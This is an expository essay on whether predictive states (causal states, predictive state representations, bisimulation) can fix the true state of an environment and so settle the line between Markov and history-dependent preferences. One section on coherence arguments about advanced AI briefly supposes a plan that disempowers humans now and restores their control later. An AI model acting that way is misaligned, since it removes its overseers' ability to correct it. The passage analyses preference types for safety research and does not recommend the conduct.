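# Can prediction single out the true state of an environment? Predictive states and the line between Markov and history-dependent preferences

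## Why the difference between valuing states and valuing histories looks arbitrary

In the theory of sequential decisions, a state summarizes whatever about the past still bears on what happens next or on how good things are. A person with Markov preferences cares about the state and is indifferent to how it came about. A person with history-dependent preferences may rank two histories differently even though both end in the same state. Suppose the same bicycle stands in the same shed, and its new owner bought it in one history and stole it in the other. Anyone who minds the difference has a history-dependent preference, but the same preference becomes Markov if the description of the state includes who paid for what.

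That last move is always available, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the distinction. The standard methods for computing optimal behaviour assume Markov rewards, and arguments about advanced AI often depend on whether a machine would care only about how the world ends up. If a longer description of the state can turn any history-dependent preference into a Markov one, the distinction seems to depend only on how we describe the state and not on the preferences themselves.

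### Agents, environments and states

In the usual model, an agent picks an action, the environment produces an observation, and the cycle repeats. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) gives limb movements and camera images as examples. The actions an agent can take and the observations it can receive form its interface. The full sequence of actions and observations so far is the history, written h. A reward is a number that scores how things are going, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. In Hutter's version, the environment sends the reward along with the observation, so the history includes rewards too. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) uses a simpler model with only a set of actions, a set of observations and a function ρ(o | h, a), the probability of observing o when the agent takes action a after history h.

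An environment in this sense may depend on the distant past in any way at all. Most of the theory assumes something tamer. A state s, computed from the history, has the Markov property when the next state depends on the history only through the present state and the present action:

P(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Hutter's examples show how much such a state may need to contain. In chess against an opponent with fixed habits, the current position is enough. A photograph of the board is not, because it does not always show whether the king and rook have ever moved, and a player may castle only if they have not. For a moving object, one location is not enough because it leaves out the velocity, but the locations at two successive moments are enough.

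A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states with this property, a set of actions, transition probabilities Tr(s, a, s′), and a reward R(s, a) that depends on the current state and action alone. Such a reward is a Markov reward. Its great convenience is the Bellman equation, which gives the value v* of being in a state:

v*(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} Tr(s, a, s′) v*(s′) ]

In the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ. The agent chooses the action that maximizes this sum. Each state needs only one value, and some optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) depends only on the current state. If the reward also depended on how the agent reached a state, the same state could have two different values and the equation would no longer hold.

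A process is fully observed when the agent sees its state directly. In a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, the environment still has a Markov state, but the agent receives only observations that depend on it. A card player, for example, sees one hand and the face-up cards and must keep track of the rest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses separate letters for the world's state, the observation and the agent's internal state, and treats all three as the same when the process is fully observed. The classical remedy for partial observation is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. Hutter points out that the belief state is a function of the history. So even if the environment has a true state, the agent can act only on some summary of what it has done and seen.

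### One bit of memory

Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, start with a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet been served. The state might list only what is currently in the room: who is there, whether anyone is asking for coffee, and whether a cup is on the table. In one history, a colleague asked for coffee five minutes ago and has been typing since. In another, nobody asked. The room looks the same in both, so the state is the same, but bringing a cup earns 1 after the first history and 0 after the second. No function R(s, a) can return both values for the same state and action, so the reward is history-dependent. Gaon and Brafman note that a learning algorithm that overlooks this may settle on always making coffee or never making it, depending on how often people ask and how large the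 penalty is for making a cup.

The repair is to add one bit, b, that records whether someone has asked for coffee and not yet been served. A request sets b to 1, a delivery sets it back to 0, and otherwise it keeps its value. The new state is the pair (room, b). Bringing coffee now earns 1 when b = 1 and 0 when b = 0, so the reward is a function of state and action. The robot needs no new sensor, because b depends only on events it has already observed. This technique, called state augmentation, adds memory of the past to the state so that a history-dependent reward becomes Markov. The task and what people in the office want are the same in both descriptions.

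The same method works for many rewards. Gaon and Brafman's other example, a reward for serving food only if the server has washed their hands and done nothing to dirty them since, also needs a single bit of memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) generalizes the idea with a finite set of memory states and rules for moving between them as events occur. In the paper's simulated office, the machine starts in one memory state and switches to another when the agent picks up coffee. Delivering the coffee from that second memory state gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while breaking a decoration at any point ends the task with no reward. The rewards are history-dependent if the state is only the agent's location, but Markov if the state also includes the memory state. A finite machine cannot handle a reward that depends on an unbounded count of how often the agent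 has visited some place.

That exception also disappears with unlimited memory, because the whole history can then serve as the state. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* sets up its transition probabilities this way, so that from history h, action a leads to each longer history (h, a, o) with probability ρ(o | h, a) and to all other histories with probability zero. The Markov property holds trivially because the state contains the entire past. For the same reason, every reward, however it depends on the past, is a function of the current state.

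An agent that takes the full history as its state never visits the same state twice, so it has no earlier experience of any state to learn from. With two actions and two possible observations, it has 4¹⁰ possible histories after ten steps, a little over a million. Hutter calls the full history "always sufficient but not very useful" as a state. For an engineer, this is reason enough to use as little memory as the task allows, but it does not settle whether the coffee reward is *really* Markov. That depends on the state description, and so far nothing has made one description more correct than another.

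### Every behaviour maximises something

For the coffee robot, all this is a modelling convenience, but it becomes a problem when we want to learn something from the claim that an agent maximises utility. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the claim is empty if utility can be a function of histories. For any policy, we can define U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum, and an agent that departs from it gets less. This construction works equally well for a robot that only twitches and for a chess champion.

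If the agent's choices affect how long the process lasts, disobeying the policy once could increase the agent's total reward. Suppose the policy walks off a cliff at step 10. Following it earns 10 in all, but an agent that refuses at step 10 and then obeys for another ninety steps earns 99. To prevent this, the reward can stop permanently after the first departure, so that it depends on whether the whole history so far conforms. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contains a reward of this sort, which the agent receives every few steps if and only if its history belongs to a chosen set H. In that paper, H is the set of histories in which an AI system avoids a list of known kinds of misbehaviour. The paper uses this reward to prove that, as long as H is not empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all stay inside H.

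Shah was responding to an argument about advanced AI that starts from coherence arguments. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the standard illustration. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. An agent that avoids all such losses must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Some writers inferred from this that a very capable AI would pursue goals in the world single-mindedly. Shah accepted the mathematics but rejected the inference, because a trader who values the round of swaps for its own sake has lost nothing.

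AI Impacts concedes that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but expects an agent that starts with ordinary goals and removes its inconsistencies to end up pursuing those goals more forcefully. This may well be right, but it rests on a guess about which preferences machines start with, and the theorems do not determine those preferences.

The claim therefore needs a smaller domain to rule out any behaviour at all. Assigning value only to final states, as *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* does, is enough, because an agent's choices can then reveal contradictory rankings.

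Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, separates preferences about future states, which depend only on how the world is after a plan ends (typically long after), from all other preferences, which can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Wanting humans to eventually wind up in control of an AI is a preference about future states, and a plan that disempowers them now and restores their control later would satisfy it. Wanting humans to *remain* in control is a preference of the other kind, because it also depends on what happens in the meantime.

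In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo contrasts utility over world-states (snapshots of the universe at one instant) with utility over world-trajectories (the entire course of events). A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco looks incoherent if only snapshots count, but may simply like round trips if trajectories count. Ngo also gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand, a natural goal whose success can't be judged from any one snapshot.

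The coffee robot's bit is a problem for both ways of drawing the line. A reader asked Byrnes to imagine a world with a logbook that records every event as it happens. A preference about events then becomes a preference about what the book contains at the end, which is part of a future state. Byrnes answered that if nobody can tamper with the book, it is more helpful to describe the agent as caring about histories. This is sensible advice, but it isn't a rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

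Ngo met the same problem in the travel example. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is a little older, possibly sunburnt, and has new memories, so the journey never ends in exactly the state where it began. Preferences over snapshots that include such details are also compatible with any sequence of choices. People ignore small differences of this kind, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to do so, and an agent could treat the exact timing of rustling leaves as decisive. Ngo concluded that the claim has content only relative to the features that humans consider important, and later added a note doubting that the two definitions were useful.

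### Letting the environment fix the state

One proposal bases that decision on the environment instead of leaving it to whoever writes the description. Two histories count as the same state if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every future course of action. A predictive state is the set of all histories that agree in this way. Predictive states are the coarsest summary of the past that still predicts the future, because they keep all and only the past details that affect what the agent could go on to observe. An agent's designer can therefore no longer add extra memory to the state to suit a preferred reward. A preference is then Markov if it depends only on the predictive state, and perhaps the current action, and history-dependent if it distinguishes between two histories in the same predictive state.

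Researchers disagree about whether the environment alone determines its true state. On one view it does, and predictive states are the true states whatever anyone wants from the environment. Others hold that goals help determine the state. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, starts with a physical state that is already Markov and derives, from a decision maker's preferences, the least extra memory needed to evaluate plans step by step, so two people in one environment may need different states. A third view is that the state also depends on the observer. Predictions are about the observations that a particular interface can deliver, so a robot with a colour camera may have to distinguish two histories that a robot with a black-and-white camera can merge.

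## How a state is built from predictions

The simplest version of the proposal leaves actions out. An observer watches a process that emits one symbol after another and uses the symbols so far, the history, to predict the symbols to come. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same group if and only if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

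h ~ h′ if and only if P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

The future here is the entire sequence still to come. Each group of histories is a causal state, the name for a predictive state in computational mechanics, which studies structure in random processes. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" to mean only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another, with some probability, and their method relies only on the probabilities of symbols. Repeated tosses of a biased coin are independent, so all histories fall into a single causal state.

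One way to find the groups is to sort histories in rounds, first by the probabilities of the next symbol, then by those of the next two symbols, and so on. Each round can split a group but never merges two. Suppose a process repeats 001 forever. After a 1, the next symbol is 0. After 10 it is 0 again, and after 100 it is 1. The first round puts the first two cases together, and the second separates them because the next two symbols are 00 in one case and 01 in the other. An observer who kept them together would predict the next symbol perfectly, but after one more 0 could not tell whether a 0 or a 1 came next. Shalizi and Crutchfield accept that a coarser summary can do just as well over a short horizon. Causal states are the best choice for predicting futures of every length, which is the hardest task.

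### An endless memory in two states

In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) use the even process as an example. A hidden machine with two states, A and B, produces the symbols. In state A, the machine emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and goes to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in pairs, so every unbroken run of 1s between two 0s has an even length.

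The observer sees the symbols but not the machine's state. The machine emits 0 only in state A and then stays there, so after any 0 the observer knows the state and can track it by counting the 1s that follow. After 01 the machine is in B, after 011 it is in A, and after 0111 it is in B again.

Remembering a fixed number of recent symbols is not always enough to identify the machine's state, however large the number. Suppose the observer keeps the last ten. A 0 followed by ten 1s leaves the machine in A, where the next symbol is 0 half the time. A 0 followed by eleven 1s leaves it in B, where a 0 is impossible. The last ten symbols are all 1s in both histories, so the observer can't tell them apart. A similar pair exists for a window of any length, though longer windows make the ambiguity rarer. A window of ten symbols contains only 1s about 3% of the time, and a window of twenty about once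 in a thousand.

Two causal states are enough to predict the machine's output, although no finite window of past symbols is. One state contains the histories that end in an even number of 1s (including none), and the other contains those that end in an odd number. Every history in the first group leaves the machine in A, so they all give the same probabilities for the future. Likewise, every history in the second group leaves it in B. The two groups can't merge because they give different probabilities for the next symbol.

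The machine enters B only from A, and does so half the time, so it spends half as much time in B as in A. The long-run probabilities are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory this takes by its entropy, the average uncertainty about which state the process is in:

H = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

The figure is a little under one bit because the two states are not equally common. An observer who recorded the last ten symbols would use far more memory and still make mistakes.

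An infinite history of nothing but 1s belongs to neither group, because it has no last 0 to count from. It has probability zero, so it makes no difference to any prediction. An observer who starts watching in the middle also has no 0 to count from at first. Before the first symbol, the machine is in A with probability 2/3. If the observer sees a 1, that probability falls to 1/2, a second 1 brings it back to 2/3, and it keeps alternating until the observer sees a 0 and knows the state. These two states of partial knowledge also give different predictions, so they count as causal states, though temporary ones. Shalizi and Crutchfield call them transient and leave them out of their main results, which concern observers with an unlimited past.

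### Why no smaller summary predicts as well

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare causal states with every other way of sorting histories into groups. Their first theorem is that causal states are sufficient, meaning that knowing the causal state lets someone predict the future as well as knowing the whole history. This follows from the construction, since all histories in the same causal state give the same probabilities for the future.

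Any other sufficient summary must subdivide the causal states. Suppose a summary merges states A and B of the even process. An observer who knows the state has one bit of uncertainty about the next symbol in A, as with a fair coin toss, and none in B. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or about 0.667 bits. (Barnett and Crutchfield print 0.918 for this quantity, but their own formula gives 0.667.) An observer who has merged the two states expects a 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. In general, the entropy of a mixture of different distributions is greater than the average of their entropies. Grouping histories from two causal states therefore always makes predictions of some stretch of the future worse, so a summary that predicts as well as the causal states must keep each of its groups inside one of them.

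Counting the exact length of the last run of 1s is one alternative to the causal states. It predicts the even process perfectly, but it has infinitely many states, one for each count 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The even counts all lie inside causal state A and the odd counts all lie inside causal state B. The entropy of the count is about 2.918 bits, which is two bits more than the entropy of the causal states, and the extra bits don't improve any prediction.

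If every group of the rival lies inside one causal state, the rival's state determines the causal state. A quantity determined by another cannot have the greater entropy of the two, so causal states are minimal, meaning they never need more memory than an equally good rival. If the rival needs exactly the same amount, the causal state also determines the rival's state, so the two summaries group histories in the same way. They can differ only on histories whose total probability is zero, such as the endless run of 1s. Causal states are unique in this sense.

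Finally, the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. If two histories in the same causal state led to different causal states after the same symbol, some future beginning with that symbol would have a different probability after one history than after the other, so the two histories could not have been in the same causal state. Causal states therefore have the Markov property. Modellers usually have to choose a state description and hope that it is Markov, but here the property follows from how the histories are grouped.

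Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems assume that the probabilities are known exactly, that symbols and time steps are discrete, that the statistics of the process don't change over time, and that the observer has no information beyond the history. They expect the results to carry over to continuous quantities with more difficult mathematics, but are less sure what the results would mean for a process whose statistics change. There can also be infinitely many causal states. Within these limits, the result is still standard. In *Taxonomy of Prediction*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) start from the same unique minimal model and add that inferring the past from the future generally requires a different model.

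### Adding actions

Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, model an agent that has a minimal predictor of its surroundings but does not act on them. For an agent that does act, the probability of an observation depends partly on what the agent does, so a history alone no longer gives probabilities for the future. Barnett and Crutchfield deal with this by treating the environment as a communication channel that receives actions and returns observations. The histories now contain both, and the equivalence is the one that defines predictive states:

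P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every possible sequence of future actions. The resulting causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, form what Barnett and Crutchfield call an ε-transducer. The corresponding model for a process without actions is an ε-machine.

One example shows why the condition covers every sequence of actions. The agent can play 0 or 1, and the observation is 1 only if both the present action and the previous one are 0. If the agent now plays 1, it observes 0 whether its previous action was 0 or 1. If it plays 0, it observes 1 after a history that ends with the action 0, and 0 after a history that ends with the action 1. The two histories therefore belong to different causal states, even though an agent that always played 1 from then on would never observe a difference.

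Without this condition, the equivalence would need a probability for each future action, so the states would describe the agent's behaviour as well as the environment. Even with the condition, the agent's behaviour determines how often each state occurs. In the example, an agent that always plays 1 keeps the environment in a single state, so the entropy is zero, while an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin visits both states equally often, so the entropy is one bit. Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence by taking the largest entropy that any pattern of actions can produce.

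They prove that the ε-transducer keeps the main properties of the ε-machine. It is sufficient, minimal and unique, and the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. Their proofs assume that the environment's rules do not change over time and that its response does not depend on the agent's future actions. The proofs concern the prediction of observations. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) show in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that the same method gives different states for other predictive tasks.

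### Storing predictions instead of histories

A causal state is a set of histories, often an infinite one, so a computer needs something more compact to store. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) proposed storing predictions. A test is an experiment the agent could carry out from now on, consisting of a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations. It succeeds if the agent takes those actions and sees exactly those observations. A predictive state representation, or PSR, uses the success probabilities of a few chosen tests as its state.

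The idea has precursors in automata theory, where researchers have worked since the 1950s on reducing machines to the fewest states that reproduce their behaviour. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) describe PSRs as the probabilistic counterpart of a method by Bainbridge and by Rivest and Schapire, which models a machine through groups of equivalent tests. They add that control theorists have also long tried to build models from inputs and outputs alone.

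Littman and Sutton's float-reset problem shows how a PSR works. The environment has five positions in a row, and the agent never sees which one it occupies. The action *float* moves it one place left or right with equal probability (at either end, it stays put if the move would take it off the row), and the observation is always 0. The action *reset* puts it at the far right, and the observation is 1 if it was already there and 0 otherwise. The agent starts at the far right. Write f0r1 for the test "float and see 0, then reset and see 1". The success probabilities of three tests are:

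| Floats since the last reset | r1 | f0r1 | f0f0r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Three | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

This is one corner of an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) call the whole table the system-dynamics matrix. They regard it as the system itself because it contains every prediction anyone could make about the system.

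The matrix is infinite, but many of its columns are redundant. Its rank is the smallest number of columns from which all the others follow as weighted sums, with the same weights for every history. If the rank is a finite number k, any k columns that are independent in this sense identify a set of core tests. The state after history h is then the list p(Q | h) of the success probabilities of the core tests Q. For any other test t there is a fixed list of weights m_t such that

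p(t | h) = p(Q | h) · m_t

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) has a version for systems whose behaviour may differ from one time step to the next, with one matrix for each step, and takes the largest of their ranks as the rank of the system.

After each action a and observation o, the PSR has to update its list. For each core test q the rule is

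p(q | h a o) = p(a o q | h) / p(a o | h)

This is the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The chance that q succeeds after a and o is the chance that o follows a and q then succeeds, divided by the chance of seeing o after a. Both are success probabilities of tests after the old history h, so the agent can compute each as a weighted sum of the numbers it already has and then discard the history.

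The even process makes a good check, since it is a system with only one available action, waiting. Its rank is 2, and the tests "0" and "1" can serve as the core. In state A their success probabilities are (1/2, 1/2), and in state B they are (0, 1). The test "10", a 1 followed by a 0, has the probability

p(10 | h) = ½ p(1 | h) − ½ p(0 | h)

which comes to 0 in A and 1/2 in B, as it should. Suppose the machine is in A and the observer sees a 1. The new probability of a 0 is 0 divided by 1/2, which is 0, so the list becomes (0, 1), the list for B. After another 1, the probability of a 0 is 1/2 divided by 1, and the list returns to (1/2, 1/2). The arithmetic tracks whether the run of 1s is even or odd, although nobody programmed it to count.

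### How many predictions a state needs

The minus sign in the last formula shows that the weights in a PSR can be negative. Updating a POMDP's belief state, by contrast, means multiplying and adding only probabilities, which are never negative. Singh and colleagues name negative weights as the main reason why PSRs can describe more systems.

Singh and colleagues first show that a POMDP with k hidden states always gives a matrix of rank k or less. Each hidden state has its own row of success probabilities, and the row for any history is an average of those k rows, weighted by the belief state. Littman and Sutton had already shown that a PSR never needs more predictions than the smallest POMDP has states. But some systems of finite rank can't be reproduced by any model with a finite number of hidden states. Singh and colleagues cite one of rank 3 by Herbert Jaeger, whose closely related observable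 operator models came before PSRs.

A system with finite rank can have infinitely many predictive states. In the float-reset problem, the probability that r1 succeeds falls after every second float and approaches 1/5 without reaching it. When two successive histories give r1 the same probability, as they do after one float and after two, they give f0r1 different probabilities. Every additional float since the last reset therefore leads to a new predictive state. The rank is only 5, so the probabilities of five core tests are enough to identify any of these states. The core tests can be r1, f0r1 and the three longer tests that add further floats. At the start their probabilities are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375. After a float, each probability moves one place to the left, and a fixed weighted sum of the old five gives the last one, which is 0.3125 after the first float.

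The number of tests a model needs also depends on whether it is limited to weighted sums. Singh and colleagues note that two tests, r1 and f0r1, are enough for the float-reset problem if the model can use other functions, because together they reveal how many floats have passed. In another example, the agent sees only the leftmost bit of a row of k bits, and can flip that bit or rotate the row in either direction. A PSR limited to weighted sums needs 2^k core tests, while one without that restriction needs only k + 1. For ten bits, that is 1,024 tests compared with 11. The rank therefore measures how compactly weighted sums can describe a system, not how many predictive states the system has.

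### Why the two constructions agree

A PSR could skip the choice of core tests and keep the success probability of every test. Its state after a history would then be that history's entire row in the system-dynamics matrix. Two histories have the same row exactly when every test has the same success probability after both, which is also the condition for belonging to the same causal state of the ε-transducer. Baltieri and colleagues describe the ε-transducer as this all-tests PSR. The two conditions match even though tests are finite and causal states are defined by infinite futures, because the probabilities of all finite stretches determine the probabilities of the infinite sequence.

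A small set of core tests groups histories in the same way as the full set of tests. If two histories have the same predictions for the core tests, they have the same predictions for every other test, because the weights used to calculate those predictions from the core tests are the same for both. There are usually several sets of core tests, and each gives a different list of numbers for the same history. They all group histories into the same states, and only that grouping matters for the line between Markov and history-dependent preferences.

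Both theories apply the same test of equivalence and differ only in which histories they apply it to. Barnett and Crutchfield assume an unlimited past and rules that never change, while Singh and colleagues start with an empty history and do not assume that the rules stay fixed. So if the observer of the even process starts with no history, the matrix includes rows for the two transient states as well as for A and B.

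The key idea in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) is that anyone who knows the expected outcome of every possible test knows everything there is to know about the state. This works better as a definition of state than as a discovery about the world. Suppose a POMDP has two hidden states that respond identically to every test, so the agent could never observe a difference between them. An agent's belief state can assign them different probabilities after different histories, but those histories may have identical rows of test predictions, in which case a PSR treats the histories as one state. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) sets out the standard form of PSRs, in which tests cover only observations, so two histories with identical rows may still earn different rewards.

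## Bisimulation: merging states that behave alike

The predictive construction starts with histories and needs no list of states. Often, though, the states are already known. An engineer may know every configuration of a machine, for example, and want a smaller model that treats some of them as one. A bisimulation is a grouping of the given states in which members of the same group behave alike, both now and at every later step.

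### Two conditions

Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig published the standard definition for Markov decision processes in 2003. Two states s and t may belong to the same class only if, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every class C

Here P(C | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to any state in C. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Castro, Panangaden and Precup, extends the first condition to random rewards. It requires equivalent states to give each possible reward with the same probability, because two random rewards can have the same average but vary by different amounts.

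Suppose a machine has two motors, uses one at a time and sometimes switches between them by itself. It is either working or jammed, which gives four states: W1 and W2 when it works on motor 1 or motor 2, and J1 and J2 when it jams with that motor in use. The agent can run the machine or repair it. Running a working machine earns 1, and everything else earns nothing. A repair always leaves the machine working on the same motor. Running it has these results:

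| From | to W1 | to W2 | to J1 | to J2 | Total to W | Total to J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| W2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| J1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| J2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We can merge W1 with W2 into a class W, and J1 with J2 into a class J. The rewards agree within each class. States in the same class can differ in their probabilities of reaching individual states, as when W1 leads to W1 with probability 0.6 and W2 leads there with probability 0.2, but their total probabilities of reaching each class are the same. The totals also match for repairs, which lead to W with probability 1 from every state. Both conditions hold, so the four states reduce to two.

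The smaller model gives the right answer to every planning problem about the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to run the machine when it works and repair it when it jams. The Bellman equation becomes

v(W) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 v(W) + 0.1 v(J)]

v(J) = 0.9 v(W)

which gives v(W) ≈ 9.17 and v(J) ≈ 8.26. Assigning 9.17 to both W1 and W2, and 8.26 to both J1 and J2, also solves the four equations of the original model.

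The first condition alone would merge too many states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) mentions CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the present reward. Predicting later rewards also requires their velocities, so a grouping that ignores these breaks the second condition.

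A merger that breaks this condition can also destroy the Markov property. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that merges two of four states, even though the same action leads from them to different places. If the agent acts at random, this action leads from the merged state to a state A half the time. But if the agent has just arrived from A by the other action, this action always leads back to A. The agent can repeat the other action any number of times before going back, so no fixed number of past steps is always enough to predict where it will end up.

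Reinforcement learning researchers also call bisimulation "model-irrelevance abstraction", as the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes. It is the strictest of the five types of state abstraction listed in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The other four keep only the values of actions or only which action is best.

### Finding the coarsest merger

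Leaving every state in its own class always satisfies both conditions, so a process usually has more than one bisimulation. There is always a single coarsest one, because any two bisimulations can be combined. Suppose one merges s with t, and another merges t with u. The combined grouping merges all states connected by a chain of such links. Each of its classes is a union of classes of the first bisimulation, so s and t have the same total probability of reaching it. Each is also a union of classes of the second, so the same is true of t and u. The combined grouping is therefore a bisimulation too.

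Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) adapts an older method for minimising automata to find this grouping. Their algorithm starts from any initial grouping and splits its blocks until, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each block. They call such a grouping homogeneous. To account for rewards, the initial grouping puts two states together only if they earn the same reward for every action.

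In the motor example, that first grouping is already homogeneous. Suppose instead that the machine jams with probability 0.2 when it runs on motor 2. W1 and W2 then have different totals, so the algorithm separates them. A repair now leads from J1 and J2 to different blocks, so the algorithm separates them too, leaving four states. Any difference in the probabilities, however small, has the same effect.

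### From lumped chains to labelled processes

The second condition is much older than the first. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell asked when several states of a Markov chain (a Markov process without actions or rewards) can be lumped together so that the result is still a Markov chain. This works from any starting point if all states in a lump have the same total probability of moving to each lump. Such a chain is called lumpable. If the agent in the motor example always runs the machine, the result is a lumpable chain with the lumps W and J.

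Computer scientists arrived at bisimulation through a different problem. Around 1980, David Park and Robin Milner wanted to know when two running processes behave equivalently. They required that each process be able to match every step of the other, and that the processes still be equivalent after the matching steps. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou later extended the idea to probabilistic processes.

*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) describes Larsen and Skou's version of bisimulation as an adaptation of lumpability to labelled Markov chains. Each state in these chains carries a label for some property, and two states may merge only if they have the same label and the same probabilities of moving into each class of equivalent states. In a Markov decision process, rewards take the place of labels. Engineers verifying a system often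 merge its equivalent states first, because the smaller model usually takes less time to check.

### One state when nothing has a label

Suppose we remove the rewards from the motor example. Nothing now distinguishes one state from another, so the first condition no longer applies. If we put all four states in one class, the second condition holds, because every action moves the machine from any state into that class with probability 1.

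The same argument works for an environment of any size. Without labels, the coarsest bisimulation merges all states into one. Fatmi and colleagues point out that all states are bisimilar if they share one label, and from then on they assume at least two labels. Dean and Givan's algorithm also leaves all states in a single block, because that block is already homogeneous.

The collapse also causes problems in practice. Neural networks that compress images into states are often trained so that each state, together with the action, predicts the next state. Allen and colleagues warn that a network can meet this requirement perfectly by turning every image into zero. Designers can prevent this by also requiring the states to predict rewards or the original images.

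Instead of either remedy, Allen and colleagues require that two successive compressed states reveal which action came between them, and that a second network be able to tell real pairs of successive states from fake ones. Their method needs no reward, but it doesn't get a state from the environment alone, because it relies on a decision about what to preserve, in this case the actions and the order of events.

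Bisimulation merges all of an environment's states into one unless we choose something to preserve, and the number of states left depends on that choice. The motor machine reduces to one state if we label nothing, two if we label the rewards, and four if we also label the motor's number. The machine's original transition probabilities are the same in all three cases.

The names of the actions can also affect which states merge. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses walking as an example. To move the free leg forward, the walker sends a command to the right leg when the left is planted, and to the left leg when the right is planted. The two situations are mirror images, but the same command has different effects in them, so ordinary bisimulation keeps them apart. A more general method, the MDP homomorphism, can merge them because it allows actions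 to be renamed from state to state.

Predictive states collapse for the same reason. Suppose the interface has only one possible observation. Every test then succeeds with certainty after every history, since the agent sees that observation whatever it does. All entries of the system-dynamics matrix are 1, its rank is 1, and all histories belong to one predictive state. The even process would have a single causal state if its two symbols were indistinguishable, although the hidden machine would still move between A and B. The need for labels is easy to overlook in the predictive construction because the interface already supplies observations, which serve as labels.

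### Histories as the states to merge

The two constructions can still disagree when both have labels, because bisimulation can keep distinctions from the state space it starts with. Castro and colleagues describe an example that amounts to two lotteries. Both give a reward of 0 at the first step and 1 at the second, then either 1 forever or 2 forever with equal probability. The draw happens during the first step in one lottery and during the second step in the other.

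Both lotteries give every sequence of payments the same probability, so no test based on payments can tell them apart. Bisimulation still separates their starting states. In the given state space, the first lottery's outcome is settled after one step while the second's is still open, so the two lotteries have moved into different classes.

The disagreement disappears if the states to be merged are the histories themselves. A history contains only what the agent has done and seen, so it can't include a secret draw. Once the agent has acted and received an observation, there is also exactly one next history. With observations as labels, the condition for merging two histories h and h′ is

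P(o, C | h, a) = P(o, C | h′, a) for every action a, observation o and class C

A grouping of histories is a bisimulation, with observations as labels, if any two histories in the same class give each observation the same probability after each action, and the same action and observation lead from both into the same class. Two histories in the same class then agree on every test, because the probability of a test is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and these match at each step. Conversely, the grouping into predictive states meets both conditions, so it is the coarsest bisimulation over histories.

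Castro and colleagues prove a version of this result for belief states, which correspond to histories once the starting belief is fixed. Their version labels the rewards as well as the observations. They also show why the condition above must check the observation and the next class together. Suppose a lamp turns red or green with equal probability. In one state a bell then rings only after red, and in the other only after green. In both states, the probability of red is one half, and so is the probability of reaching a situation in which the bell will ring. A weaker condition that checked these two probabilities separately would merge the states, even though after red the bell rings in one and stays silent in the other.

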